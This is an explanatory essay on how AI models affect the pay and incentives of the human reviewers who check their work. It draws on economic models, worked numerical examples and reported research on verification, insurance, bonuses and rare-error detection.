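| 0 | 0.36 | Does routine work with help from people | 0.27 |
| 0.425 (same as the AI) | 0.58 | Works alone | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | Helps other people | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | Reviews machines | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.58 | Reviews machines | 2.00 |

Everyone above a knowledge level of about 0.61 gains and everyone below it loses. The people who know least now compete with machines, and the best experts help machines instead of them. Ide and Talamàs show that a person at the AI's own level always loses and that the most knowledgeable people always gain, provided answering requests is quick enough and the AI can't solve everything. A much better AI can also benefit the people who know least by giving them cheap advice. With an AI at level 0.85, the lowest wage is 0.43, up from 0.36 before AI.

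These results depend on being able to measure everyone's knowledge on one scale. In the health care example, a person who is worse than the machine at diagnosis can still be a valuable reviewer, so an overall test score may be a poor guide to what that person should earn.

### Competition from other people

In the example with the AI at level 0.425, the share of people who answer requests from others or from machines rises from 24% to 47%. The newcomers don't lower reviewers' pay, because compute is abundant and each newcomer can work with machines that previously worked alone.

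A single employer, however, has a limited number of requests. Suppose an hour spent on a company's most urgent requests is worth $60, and each additional reviewer would work on less urgent ones. If people can learn the job in a week and similar jobs pay $20 an hour, the company will keep hiring until another reviewer would add only about $20 an hour. All the reviewers then earn about $20 an hour, including those on urgent requests, because the company could easily replace them. The company keeps the difference, or passes it on to customers if it has to compete on price.

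Entry is slower when reviewers need years of experience. Catalini and colleagues worry that entry may almost stop because AI is taking over the junior work in which people learn to recognize mistakes, a problem they call the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, long-run experience equals the share of time spent on ordinary work and practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. Suppose people spend 40% of their time on ordinary work and 10% on practice, and lose a tenth of their skill each year. If ordinary work falls to 10%, experience eventually falls from 5 units to 2, unless people practice more. Meanwhile, pay for existing experts could rise because few others could replace them.

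### Competition from automated reviewers

An employer may also be able to use an AI system as the reviewer. If it helps with a share *p*ₐ of requests and costs *k* per request, the most the employer would pay a person who helps with a share *p* is

*k* + *v* × (*p* − *p*ₐ) per request.

Suppose a person helps with 6.5% of requests and each useful review is worth $100. Without an alternative, the firm could pay up to $6.50 per request, or $39 an hour at six requests an hour. An automated reviewer that helps with 5% of requests for 10 cents each lowers this to $1.60 per request, or $9.60 an hour. The firm might also use both and have the person check only what the automated reviewer let through. The person's value would then depend on how often they catch the errors it missed, which was only about one in 20 in Anthropic's test.

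Automated reviewers are already good at some kinds of checking. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system that judges whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It agrees with human judges as often as they agree with one another, and it almost never accepts a failed task as a success. Two older systems accepted at least 22% and 45% of failed tasks. Using a newer AI model in the older systems helped only a little, so most of the improvement came from better design. These results concern completed tasks, so they don't show how well the system would catch rare harmful actions. Agreement with people also doesn't prove accuracy, because people and machines can make the same mistakes.

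An automated reviewer may be worth less than it seems, mainly because it can share the agent's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of test errors written by people. If an agent makes 100 errors, the employer would expect 20 to remain. But if half of the agent's errors come from misunderstandings the reviewer shares, it misses those 50 and catches only 40 of the others, so 60 remain. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an "illusion" for this reason. A person who makes different mistakes from the machine can still be worth paying, even if they catch fewer errors overall.

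*Three Ceilings* (2026) notes an exception for checks that don't draw on the AI's judgment, such as a compiler, a formal proof checker or an independent set of accounts. These checks are unlikely to repeat the AI's errors, and they can lower a reviewer's pay much further because an employer can rely on them without a human reviewer. However, they cover only what someone can state precisely. A proof checker can establish that a program meets its specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification describes what the customer wanted.

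Reviewers may also help build their own competition, since a firm can use their decisions to train an automated reviewer. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". Suppose a review pays $8 today, but the data from it lowers the future pay of 1,000 reviewers by $20 in total. The reviewers would be better off as a group if they all refused the work. But whoever does the review earns $8 and loses only two cents of future pay, so they all accept.

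### Verification and insurance as the scarce resources

Catalini and colleagues give a rival account of who benefits. They argue that as AI makes work cheap, the gains will go to people who can verify the work and firms that can insure it. Economists call such gains rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a person or resource in its current use.

Their account gives each task two costs. The cost of automating it falls as computing power and knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it equals an expert's wage times the time it takes for the truth to become known, divided by the expert's experience. Firms can safely automate a task when both costs are low enough. In what they call the "runaway risk zone", automation is cheap but verification costs more than a firm will spend, and the firm may use the AI anyway.

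Finding out whether a reviewer was right can take much longer than the review itself. A programmer may learn within seconds whether code runs, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a company was a good investment. Catalini and colleagues treat a verifier as responsible for the outcome throughout the wait, which adds a cost that the wage formula leaves out. If one in every 1,000 requests led to a mistaken approval that cost the reviewer $2,000, the reviewer would need another $2 per request to break even. At six requests an hour, that adds $12 to the hourly wage without making the reviewer better off.

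Catalini and colleagues also assume that pay rises faster than experience. If quadrupling an expert's experience makes their pay eight times as high, the expert works four times as fast but each verification costs twice as much. Ide and Talamàs instead predict that a reviewer who rescues twice as many tasks earns twice as much, so firms pay the same for each rescue whoever makes it. Catalini and colleagues don't derive their assumption from competition between firms. Their core model takes wages and verification budgets as given, so their account can't predict what a reviewer will earn.

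Insurance could let someone other than the reviewer receive the gain. Suppose an AI system fails on 1% of tasks and each failure costs the customer $10,000. A firm that promises to cover the loss can charge up to $100 per task. If it charges the full $100 and spends $20 on reviewers who reduce the failure rate to 0.4%, it pays out $40 per task on average and has $40 left. A firm with few rivals can keep this $40, but when many firms can make the same promise, competition passes it on to customers or reviewers, whichever are harder to find.

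Catalini and colleagues expect few firms to compete in insuring AI work, because an insurer needs enough capital to survive large losses and good records of past failures to set its prices. They also expect a premium for provenance, meaning reliable records of which model, tools and people produced a result, because such records make checking cheaper. The best experts would then gather in the few firms that insure AI work. A market of this kind has begun to form, and *Three Ceilings* mentions dedicated AI liability programs at Lloyd's and Munich Re. Finding out who receives the gain would require comparing what these insurers earn after claims with what they pay the people who check the work.

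## Predicting how pay changes when the machines improve

An employer has to recalculate what an hour of review is worth whenever a better AI model arrives. The wage is review capacity times the chance that a review helps. Better machines fail less often, so each reviewer can serve more of them, but this does not by itself raise pay because neither factor includes the number of machines per reviewer. The change in pay depends on which requests the improvement removes and how many of the remaining ones a reviewer can solve.

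### One kind of knowledge

In the simplest case, all knowledge lies on a single scale, and a person or machine at level 0.9 can solve 90% of problems. The table shows what happens as the AI improves when the reviewer is at level 0.9 and handles a request in half the time a machine spends on a problem (*c* = 0.5). All amounts are in completed tasks per unit of time.

| AI's level | Machines per reviewer | Tasks the team completes | Rent on the machines | Reviewer's wage |
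|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 9.0 | 8.00 | 1.00 |

The team's output triples while the reviewer's pay falls by 40%. Each machine rents for what it could produce alone, so the firm pays more for each machine, and it also rents more of them. Total rent grows by 6.67 tasks, which is more than the 6-task growth in output.

This happens because a better machine sends the reviewer a larger share of problems that the reviewer can't solve. The reviewer answers two requests per unit of time in all three rows. Out of every 100 problems, 10 are too hard for both the reviewer and the machine. A machine at level 0.4 passes 60 problems to the reviewer, so one request in six is hopeless. A machine at level 0.8 passes on only 20, including the same 10, so half of the reviewer's time is wasted.

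When ability is measured on a single scale, a reviewer who can help at all ranks above the machine, so the reviewer could already solve every problem the machine learns to solve. Pay therefore falls with each improvement, except for a reviewer who can solve everything, who would earn 2 throughout because no request is ever hopeless. Once the machine passed a level of about 0.82, the reviewer in the table would earn more by working alone for 0.9 than by reviewing.

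### Two kinds of knowledge

Improving the machine can raise reviewers' pay when the machine is better than the person at something. In the health care example, the machine's levels are 0.8 for diagnosis and 0.2 for conversation, and the person's are 0.5 and 0.6. Fifty machines send 42 requests an hour, reviewers rescue 16 of them, and the wage is 0.762.

Suppose a new model raises the machine's level in diagnosis, its stronger skill, from 0.8 to 0.9. On average, 5 of the 50 patients have conditions that only the new model can diagnose. The machine treats one of them alone. For two others, it supplies the diagnosis and the reviewer handles the conversation. Neither can handle the conversation with the last two. The machines now send 41 requests, reviewers rescue 18, and the wage rises to 2 × 18/41 = 0.878.

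Now suppose the new model is instead better at conversation, with its level rising from 0.2 to 0.3. The machines treat four more patients alone, all of whom the reviewers would have rescued anyway. That leaves 38 requests and 12 rescues, so the wage falls to 2 × 12/38 = 0.632. Machines and reviewers together still treat 24 patients an hour, but the machines' owners receive 12 tasks in rent instead of 8. The firm also needs 19 reviewers instead of 21, so output per reviewer rises by a tenth even though pay falls by a sixth.

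In their August 2024 draft, Ide and Talamàs prove that pay falls when the AI improves at something it does worse than people, and rises when it improves at something it does better. This holds for almost any distribution of difficulties, as long as people and machines work together and compute is abundant. They relate the result to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which asks whether a machine can imitate a person so well that nobody can tell the difference. If pay is plotted for all possible machines, it is lowest around the machine that most resembles the person, a region they call the Turing Valley.

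Improving only the machine's conversation first lowers pay, then raises it. As the machine's level in conversation rises from 0.2 to 0.6, where it equals the person's, pay falls from 0.762 to 0.312, barely more than the 0.30 people could earn alone. In the last part of this range, people do better by working first and then consulting the machine. Beyond 0.6, the machine is ahead on both parts, and pay rises again, reaching 0.52 when the machine's conversation is perfect.

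Real models usually improve at several things at once. The following table raises both levels together.

| Machine's levels (diagnosis, conversation) | Machines per reviewer | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.1 | 2.06 | 0.557 |
| 0.5, 0.2 | 2.22 | 0.444 |
| 0.7, 0.25 | 2.42 | 0.594 |
| 0.9, 0.3 | 2.74 | 0.740 |

At first the machine is worse than the person at both diagnosis and conversation, and pay falls as the machine improves. Once it is better than the person at diagnosis, further improvement there raises pay by more than improvement in conversation lowers it. If AI starts out worse than people at everything and improves gradually, the 2024 draft implies that pay must fall before it can rise, and that it may never rise. Ide and Talamàs suggest temporary income support while pay is falling, or a rule that developers may release a new model only after a large enough improvement.

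People and machine owners may also want different machines. The person in the example earns the most when the AI is perfect at diagnosis and hopeless at conversation. Each reviewer then serves two machines and earns 1.2, and the rent is zero because a machine alone can treat nobody. If the AI were perfect at both, the person would earn 0.65. With six machines per person, total output would rise from 1.2 to 6.65 tasks per person, but the machines' owners would receive 6, which is more than the whole increase.

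When people differ in knowledge, an improvement can raise one group's pay while lowering another's. In an example from the 2024 draft, experts know more than non-experts about both parts of every problem. Some non-experts consult machines and others consult experts. The AI then improves at a part where it is worse than everyone. The non-experts' pay falls, for the reason already given, and so does total pay. The experts' pay rises because the non-experts they help now work for less, so the experts can keep more of what they produce together.

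### When the reviewer has to start over

These results all assume that the person and the machine can combine partial solutions. For example, the reviewer can accept the machine's diagnosis and supply only the conversation with the patient. In practice, the reviewer may be unable to check the diagnosis, or the machine may give an answer that can't be separated into parts. The reviewer then has to treat the patient from the beginning. In their July 2026 revision, Ide and Talamàs show that the valley result depends on this assumption. Progress on the machine's weak side always lowers reviewers' pay when partial solutions can be fully combined, but it can raise or lower pay when they can't be combined.

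To see why, divide the requests into those the reviewer can solve alone and those nobody can solve. When the machine improves on its weak side, it starts to solve some requests of both sorts. Losing a solvable request hurts the reviewer, but losing a hopeless one saves time. According to Proposition 1 of the revision, pay rises if

share of hopeless requests removed > share of solvable requests removed,

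and falls if the inequality goes the other way.

In the health care example without integration, the reviewers can solve 10 of the 42 requests and nobody can solve the other 32. Raising the machine's conversation from 0.2 to 0.3 removes, on average, 2.5 of the 10 solvable requests (25%) and 1.5 of the 32 unsolvable ones (5%). The wage falls from 0.476 to 0.395.

Pay can never rise this way if difficulties are evenly spread and unrelated, as they are in this example. It can rise only if the reviewer lacked the other part in most of the newly solved cases. For example, the new model might learn to explain genetic test results, and nearly all the patients who need that explanation might have rare diseases that the reviewer can't diagnose.

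Ide and Talamàs construct an example to show that reviewers' wages can either rise or fall when the machines improve. The revision sets *c* to 1, so the wage equals the chance that a review helps. The wage starts at 1/3, and the size of the change depends on a small number, ε. With ε = 0.02, the wage rises to 0.351 in one case and falls to 0.316 in the other.

Simple counts give the same figures. Suppose reviewers can solve 200 of 600 requests, and a new model takes over 30 of the 600. If reviewers could have solved none of those 30, they solve 200 of the remaining 570, or 0.351. If they could have solved 20 of them, they solve 180 of 570, or 0.316. The machine's overall success rate rises by the same amount in both cases, so it wouldn't show which one had happened.

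The revision also reverses the order, so that people try each problem first and machines work on what is left. Suppose people solve 30% of problems alone, and an improvement lets the machine solve a tenth of the problems people can't solve and a twentieth of those they can. Output rises by 0.07 tasks per person, since machines only receive the problems people can't solve. The rent on the machine time each person uses rises by just under 0.06, so each person gains about 0.01. If the improvement had affected equal shares of both groups of problems, people would have gained nothing.

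### Three changes in the referral pool

The results differ because an improvement can change the referral pool, the set of problems the machine has tried and failed to solve, in three ways. In automation, the machine solves a problem that the reviewer previously solved after the machine failed. In augmentation, the machine still fails, but its partial work is now good enough for the reviewer to finish. In the third case, the machine alone solves a problem that neither could solve before.

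Suppose there are *R* requests, of which reviewers rescue *S*. If an improvement automates *a* of the rescued problems, augments *g* of the hopeless ones and solves *u* other hopeless ones outright, the new chance that a review helps is

(*S* − *a* + *g*) / (*R* − *a* − *u*).

With *p* = *S*/*R* for the old chance, a little algebra shows that pay rises if

*g* + *p* × *u* > (1 − *p*) × *a*.

Augmentation is worth the most to a reviewer because it turns a wasted review into a useful one. Removing a hopeless request only frees time for an average request, which succeeds with probability *p*. If reviews help a third of the time, two such removals make up for one automated problem. If reviews help 90% of the time, automation hardly matters, because the next request is nearly always as good as the automated one.

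This settles a case left open earlier, in which new machines raise the success rate from 40% to 70% and reviewers had been rescuing 20 of the 60 failures in every 100 tasks. The new machines complete 30 more tasks per 100 alone. Without augmentation, pay rises if reviewers had been rescuing fewer than a third of those 30. If they had been rescuing 8, they still rescue 12 of the 30 remaining failures, and the chance that a review helps rises from 33% to 40%. If they had been rescuing 14, only 6 rescues remain and the chance falls to 20%.

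An employer can estimate the three numbers before switching to a new model by running it on old requests. Suppose reviewers rescued 200 of 600 old requests, and the new model solves 150 of the 600 without help. If 90 of those 150 were rescues, 110 rescues remain among the other 450 requests, and the chance that a review helps falls from 33% to 24%. If only 30 were rescues, 170 remain, and the chance rises to 38%. To measure augmentation, reviewers then have to retry the remaining failures with the new model's partial work in front of them. If they can now finish 20 more in the second case, the chance rises to 190/450, or 42%.

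The test should include a sample of tasks that the old model completed correctly. The new model may fail at some of these, which adds requests that the old records don't contain. The new model must also detect its own failures in normal use.

The forecast changes when a rule sends every task to a person. Suppose machines get 90 tasks in 100 right and reviewers correct 4 of the 10 errors. A new model gets 99 right, and reviewers would still correct 40% of the errors. They review the same 100 tasks, but the chance that a review helps has fallen from 4% to 0.4%. Reviewers save no time when the machine learns to solve a hopeless case, because they have to review it anyway. Only augmentation, or a greater loss from each error, can raise the value of their corrections.

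### Pay and hours of work

A higher wage doesn't mean more work for reviewers. The hours an employer needs are

reviewer hours = tasks × request rate × time per request.

A company with one million tasks, a request rate of 5% and six minutes per request needs 5,000 hours of human review. If better machines cut the request rate to 1% and the company takes on three million tasks, it needs 3,000 hours. The number of tasks would have to grow fivefold, to five million, to keep all the reviewers busy.

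The time per request may also change, and it would probably rise if the machines take over the easy cases first. At ten minutes per request, the three million tasks would again need 5,000 hours of review. But each reviewer would handle six requests an hour instead of ten, so their pay would fall by 40% unless a larger share of their reviews helped or each useful review was worth more.

Ide and Talamàs assume an endless supply of tasks, so better machines never leave reviewers without work in their model. Real companies have a limited number of customers, so growth in tasks must be forecast separately and depends on how much lower costs increase demand.

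Reviewers' total pay is their hours times their hourly wage. The request rate and the time per request cancel, leaving the number of rescued tasks times the value of each. When the machines' success rate rises from 40% to 70% and rescues fall from 20 to 12 per 100 tasks, total pay for the same number of tasks falls by 40%, even though the hourly wage rises by a fifth. The performance gap is a good guide to total pay but not to the hourly wage.

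### OpenAI's figures on research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's own AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures on how often the agents finish work without human intervention. In October 2026, they did so for an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

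If every task that an agent didn't finish alone had produced one request, the request rate for the shorter tasks would have fallen from 77% to 54%. If each request had taken as long as before, researchers would have spent 30% less time helping with the same number of tasks. Giving the agents 43% more tasks would have brought that time back to its previous level. For the longer tasks, the request rate would have fallen from 87% to 65%, and keeping researchers' time the same would have taken 34% more tasks.

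Researchers may well have delegated that much more. The value of the median researcher's daily agent use rose by 62% between September and October, to $2,400 at list prices. But OpenAI attributes part of the increase to more expensive models and changes in how the agents behave, so the 62% doesn't measure growth in the number of tasks.

A task that an agent doesn't finish alone doesn't always lead to a request for review. A researcher may abandon it, start the agent again with better instructions or do the whole job personally. Researchers may also review work that an agent finished alone, and the success rate doesn't measure the time this takes. A task that an agent doesn't finish alone isn't always a failure, either. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents wrote code for running and serving models without help in 25%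 of cases, and summarizes this by saying that agents "fail 75%" of such tasks. Some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in, and those are the tasks reviewers are paid for.

Success also varies by type of work. Agents monitored training runs for problems without help 79% of the time. If researchers split their tasks equally between monitoring and serving code, the average success rate would be 52%. If they came to trust the agents more and made nine in ten tasks serving code, the average would fall to 30%, even though the agents were as good as before. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, so the rise since March may not be purely a gain in ability.

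The published figures don't include the success rate with help, so we can't tell from them how the value of an hour of help changed. Suppose agents had been leaving 77 of every 100 tasks unfinished, and researchers had been rescuing 50 of those, or 65%. By October, agents were finishing 23 more tasks alone. Without any augmentation, an hour of help became more valuable only if researchers had been rescuing fewer than 15 of those 23. OpenAI could find out by checking its records of what people did when agents got stuck in March.

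### When firms reorganize

These forecasts keep the arrangement of work the same and give each completed task a fixed value. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) lets both change. It models firms that choose their size and their mix of people and AI agents, and divides the effect of better AI on wages into two parts. The technology effect is the change in what people are worth within existing firms. The reorganization effect is the change in wages that results when firms adjust their size and composition to better AI, and it can reverse the technology effect.

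Suppose a new model sends a person 30 requests per 100 tasks. The person can rescue 12 of them, so the chance that a review helps is 40%, up from 33% with the old model. But the new model is also good enough to review its own kind of work, so the firm has a second copy handle requests before they reach the person. The copy resolves 10, including 9 that the person could have rescued. The person receives the other 20 and can rescue 3, so the chance falls to 15%, whereas a forecast that ignored the second copy would have predicted a rise.

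Imas and colleagues work through an example with 14 people. Six are good at coding and poor at writing, six are the reverse, and two are poor at both but help others work together. A firm's weaker skill limits its output, so coders and writers produce far more in mixed teams than apart. Without AI, these specialists earn 4.15 each and the coordinators earn 2.41. Firms can then rent any number of AI agents, which match the average person in both task skills and coordination, for 1 each. All 14 people keep their jobs, but the specialists' wage falls to 2.90 and the coordinators' to 1.30.

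Wages fall here because the additional AI output lowers the price of what everyone produces. Ide and Talamàs rule out this effect by fixing the value of a task at one. For a reviewer, it would lower the value of a rescued task. If that value drops from $20 to $15 while the chance that a review helps rises from 33% to 40%, a reviewer who handles two requests an hour is worth $12.00 an hour instead of $13.33.

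Who loses the most depends on what the AI gets better at. When its task skills exceed everyone's but its coordination doesn't improve, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 compared with 0.39) because they can raise the output of very capable agents. When its coordination improves greatly instead, some coordinators lose their jobs while specialists keep theirs. A reviewer who mainly keeps many agents working together may therefore be safe when one new model arrives but lose work when a later one coordinates better.

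Jobs can also disappear at very different speeds. In one case, Imas and colleagues set a higher outside option than before and model a firm that employs both people and AI. As the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, the firm gradually cuts its specialists from 4.58 to none. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) In another case, the specialists work in firms without AI, and the AI's coordination improves instead. All twelve specialists stay employed until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms made up entirely of AI agents become cheaper and all twelve lose their jobs at once. Because employment is steady until then, earlier employment figures could not have been used to predict the losses.

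Imas and colleagues chose the formulas behind these numbers for illustration, and they stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. None of the 14 people reviews requests, so the wages don't apply to reviewers. The example still gives an employer reasons to check the final product's price and competitors' plans, as well as its own records, before predicting what it will pay.

### How far firms will improve their machines

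For many tasks, a firm can influence an AI's success rate by choosing how much to spend on adapting a general model to its own work, though forecasts usually treat that rate as given. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. More data, more training and larger models all make an AI more accurate, but each addition helps less than the one before. Good accuracy may therefore be cheap, while near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation, where the AI does part of the work and people do the rest, is often the cheapest option and may last rather than lead to full automation.

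Suppose a firm handles 100,000 cases a year, sends every failure to a reviewer and pays $2 per review. It can pay for greater accuracy in three steps.

| Improvement in accuracy | Reviews saved per year | Money saved per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 95% | 5,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| 95% to 98% | 3,000 | $6,000 | $5,000 |
| 98% to 99% | 1,000 | $2,000 | $15,000 |

The firm stops at 98% and keeps paying for 2,000 reviews a year, even though a better machine is technically possible. If ten such firms shared one model, the last step would save them a combined $20,000, so they would take it. How long a reviewer's job lasts therefore depends partly on who is paying for the improvements. Improvements are more likely for a task that thousands of companies share than for one that a single company does its own way.

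Li and colleagues applied their method to computer vision, or AI that interprets images. They combined US data on 420 tasks in 263 occupations with a survey of 3,778 people who knew the work. They found that firms acting separately would gain from automating work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks, mostly by automating part of a task. The share was much higher when the whole economy shared the same systems, and people then kept only a small part of each automated task. The 11% figure covers only computer vision at the prices and abilities the study used, so it probably understates what firms would automate with current models, which can do many more kinds of work and need less adapting.

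The same reasoning limits how far reviewers' pay can rise. In the table, the last step isn't worth taking while a review costs $2. If reviewers became scarce and the price of a review went above $15, the firm would take the step alone and halve the number of reviews it buys.

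## Paying reviewers to stay attentive when errors are rare

The wage formula assumes that reviewers spend their paid hours reviewing. An employer can't easily tell whether they do, because an approval after careful reading looks the same as one after a glance. If the machines err in one case in a hundred, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time. Employers may therefore have to tie pay to results, which gets harder as the machines improve.

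### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose that reviewing a case carefully, instead of just approving it, takes effort that the reviewer would make for *e* dollars. A share *q* of cases contain an error (*q* stood for the request rate earlier), and care raises the chance of catching an error by *d*. The employer pays a bonus *b* for each error caught. Care then raises the reviewer's expected bonus by *q* × *d* × *b*, so it is worth the effort only if

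*b* ≥ *e* / (*q* × *d*).

With *e* = $1 and *d* = 0.8, the bonus must be at least $12.50 when 10% of cases contain an error, and $125 when 1% do.

The larger bonus doesn't have to cost the employer more, because the employer pays it a tenth as often. If a careless reviewer catches nothing, a careful one earns either $12.50 on 8% of cases or $125 on 0.8%, an average of $1 per case either way. In principle, the employer only has to pay for the reviewer's effort.

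In practice, keeping reviewers attentive can cost more when errors are rare, partly because most people dislike uncertain pay. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day earns an average of $50 a day in bonuses whether 10% or 1% of cases contain an error. At 10%, they go without a bonus on fewer than two days in a hundred. At 1%, they go without one on two days in three, despite working just as hard. Most people would want more than $50 on average to accept that uncertainty.

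The bonus also rewards false alarms. At the 1% error rate, a reviewer who flags every case without reading it catches every error and earns $1.25 per case. To prevent this, the employer would have to deduct at least $1.27 for each correct case flagged. Even then, reviewers would gain by flagging any case that seems to have more than about a 1% chance of containing an error, so the employer would have many flags to sort through.

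An employer could instead fine reviewers for each error they miss. By the same reasoning, the fine would have to be $125 at the 1% error rate. Even a careful reviewer misses one error in five, so they would pay this fine about once every ten working days. Few people would take such a job, and the law may forbid deducting the fines from wages. Economists use "limited liability" to mean a rule that pay can't fall below a minimum, usually zero.

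### The contracting paradox

To pay for catches, the employer must know that the machine was wrong and that the reviewer corrected the error. Some employers see only whether the final result is correct. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that paying for correct results becomes very expensive as AI gets more reliable, a problem they call the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends this result.

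In this setting, an AI's answers are sometimes wrong, and a worker can either submit them as they are or make an effort to find and correct errors. The employer can't see the effort, so it pays for correct results, and pay can't be negative. At an error rate of 1%, a careless worker's results are correct in 99% of cases, and those of a careful worker who corrects 80% of errors are correct in 99.8%. To make $1 worth of effort worthwhile, the employer has to pay 1/0.008 = $125 for each correct result. The worker collects this on nearly every case, mostly for answers the AI got right on its own, so the average pay is $124.75 per case. At an error rate of 10%, the average is $12.25.

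In general, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*q*. Checking a random tenth of the results doesn't help, because the employer would then have to pay $1,250 for each correct result among those checked, which comes to the same average. Yin and colleagues also prove that more complicated rules can't solve the problem if they reward only correct results. Such rules may slow the growth in pay, but the pay needed still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

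The following table shows when a firm would drop the reviewer, if each uncorrected error costs it $1,000. All amounts are averages per case.

| Share of cases with an error | Reviewer's pay | Cost of errors the reviewer misses | Total cost with a reviewer | Total cost without a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.25 | $20 | $32.25 | $100 |
| 8% | $15.38 | $16 | $31.38 | $80 |
| 4% | $31.00 | $8 | $39.00 | $40 |
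| 2% | $62.25 | $4 | $66.25 | $20 |
| 1% | $124.75 | $2 | $126.75 | $10 |

Once the error rate falls below about 4%, the firm saves money by dropping the reviewer and accepting the errors. At 1%, careful review would still prevent $8 of losses per case for $1 of effort, but the firm would have to pay the reviewer much more than $1 to get that effort. The firm is also worse off with machines that err in 4% of cases than with machines that err in 8%. The error rate has to fall to about 3% before the firm does better than it did at 8%.

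The numbers are invented, but they lead to the responses that Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes. Firms may limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

The same article recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. Suppose the AI errs in 1% of cases, and all the errors fall in a tenth of cases that the reviewer can recognize. The error rate in that tenth is 10%, so reviewing only those cases costs $12.25 each, or about $1.23 when spread over all cases. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to step in as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing the AI's work. Cachon also recommends making inspection easier. Halving the effort it takes would halve the reviewer's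 pay at every error rate in the table.

Firms may also keep the person and give up on careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes adequate work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose that careful work always succeeds, careless work succeeds half the time, and a success is worth $18 to the firm. Careful work costs the worker $10 of effort and careless work $6, and the worker won't take the job unless pay exceeds the cost of effort by at least $2. The firm can get careful work by paying $12 for each success, which leaves it $6.

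AI then cuts the effort to $9 for careful work and $2 for careless work. At $12 per success, the worker would now do better by being careless. To get careful work, the firm has to offer $14, which leaves it $4. Paying a flat $4 for careless work leaves it $5 on average. The firm therefore chooses careless work, although careful work would create more value after subtracting effort ($9 compared with $7). It also earns less than it did before the AI was introduced.

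### When workers stop checking

Many workers can also choose whether to use the AI at all. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, accept an AI's result, or check the AI's result and redo the task after finding an error. The worker knows how reliable the AI is and weighs the effort of each option against its chance of success.

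In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. If doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, accepting the AI's result unchecked saves the worker that unit but lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to the worker. A worker who is poor at checking therefore does the task by hand.

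Now suppose a better AI succeeds 70% of the time. The worker loses only 0.7 units by accepting its result, which is less than the effort saved, so the worker stops doing the task by hand. The better AI therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. The table compares this worker with one who does the task by hand equally well but is much better at checking.

| | AI succeeds 65% of the time | AI succeeds 70% of the time |
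|---|---|---|
| Poor checker | Works by hand, succeeds 75% of the time | Accepts the AI's result, succeeds 70% of the time |
| Good checker | Checks the AI's result, succeeds 77% of the time | Checks the AI's result, succeeds 79% of the time |

Even the good checker puts in less effort with the better AI and catches 41% of its errors instead of 45%. The poor checker switches suddenly, because in this model delegating only some of the work is never best. An employer might therefore see no decline in quality through several upgrades and then a large decline after the next. The example also suggests testing reviewers on how well they check work, because skill at doing the work didn't distinguish the good checker from the poor one.

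Huang and colleagues consider paying workers directly for checking, if the employer can observe it. When the employer covers a fifth of the cost of checking, more workers check, but the poor checker in the table would start only if the employer covered more than two-fifths.

These values are illustrative, but Huang and colleagues use data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases to show how an employer could estimate them. The clinician was right about all the conditions in 17 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right in 14. Reading with the AI took about a third less time. This is consistent with a worker saving effort and doing less accurate work as a result, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

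### Why people miss rare errors

The models treat attention as a choice that the right payment can change. Experiments on visual search suggest that this is only partly true. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Trained people miss them too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners.

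When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains. They also raise fewer false alarms, so part of the change is that they need more evidence before reporting a target. Pay can partly offset these effects. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. But how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward for finding it.

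The amount by which care raises the chance of catching an error, *d*, may fall along with the error rate, *q*. If *d* is only 0.6 at a 1% error rate, the bonus has to be $167 instead of $125, and each careful review prevents fewer errors.

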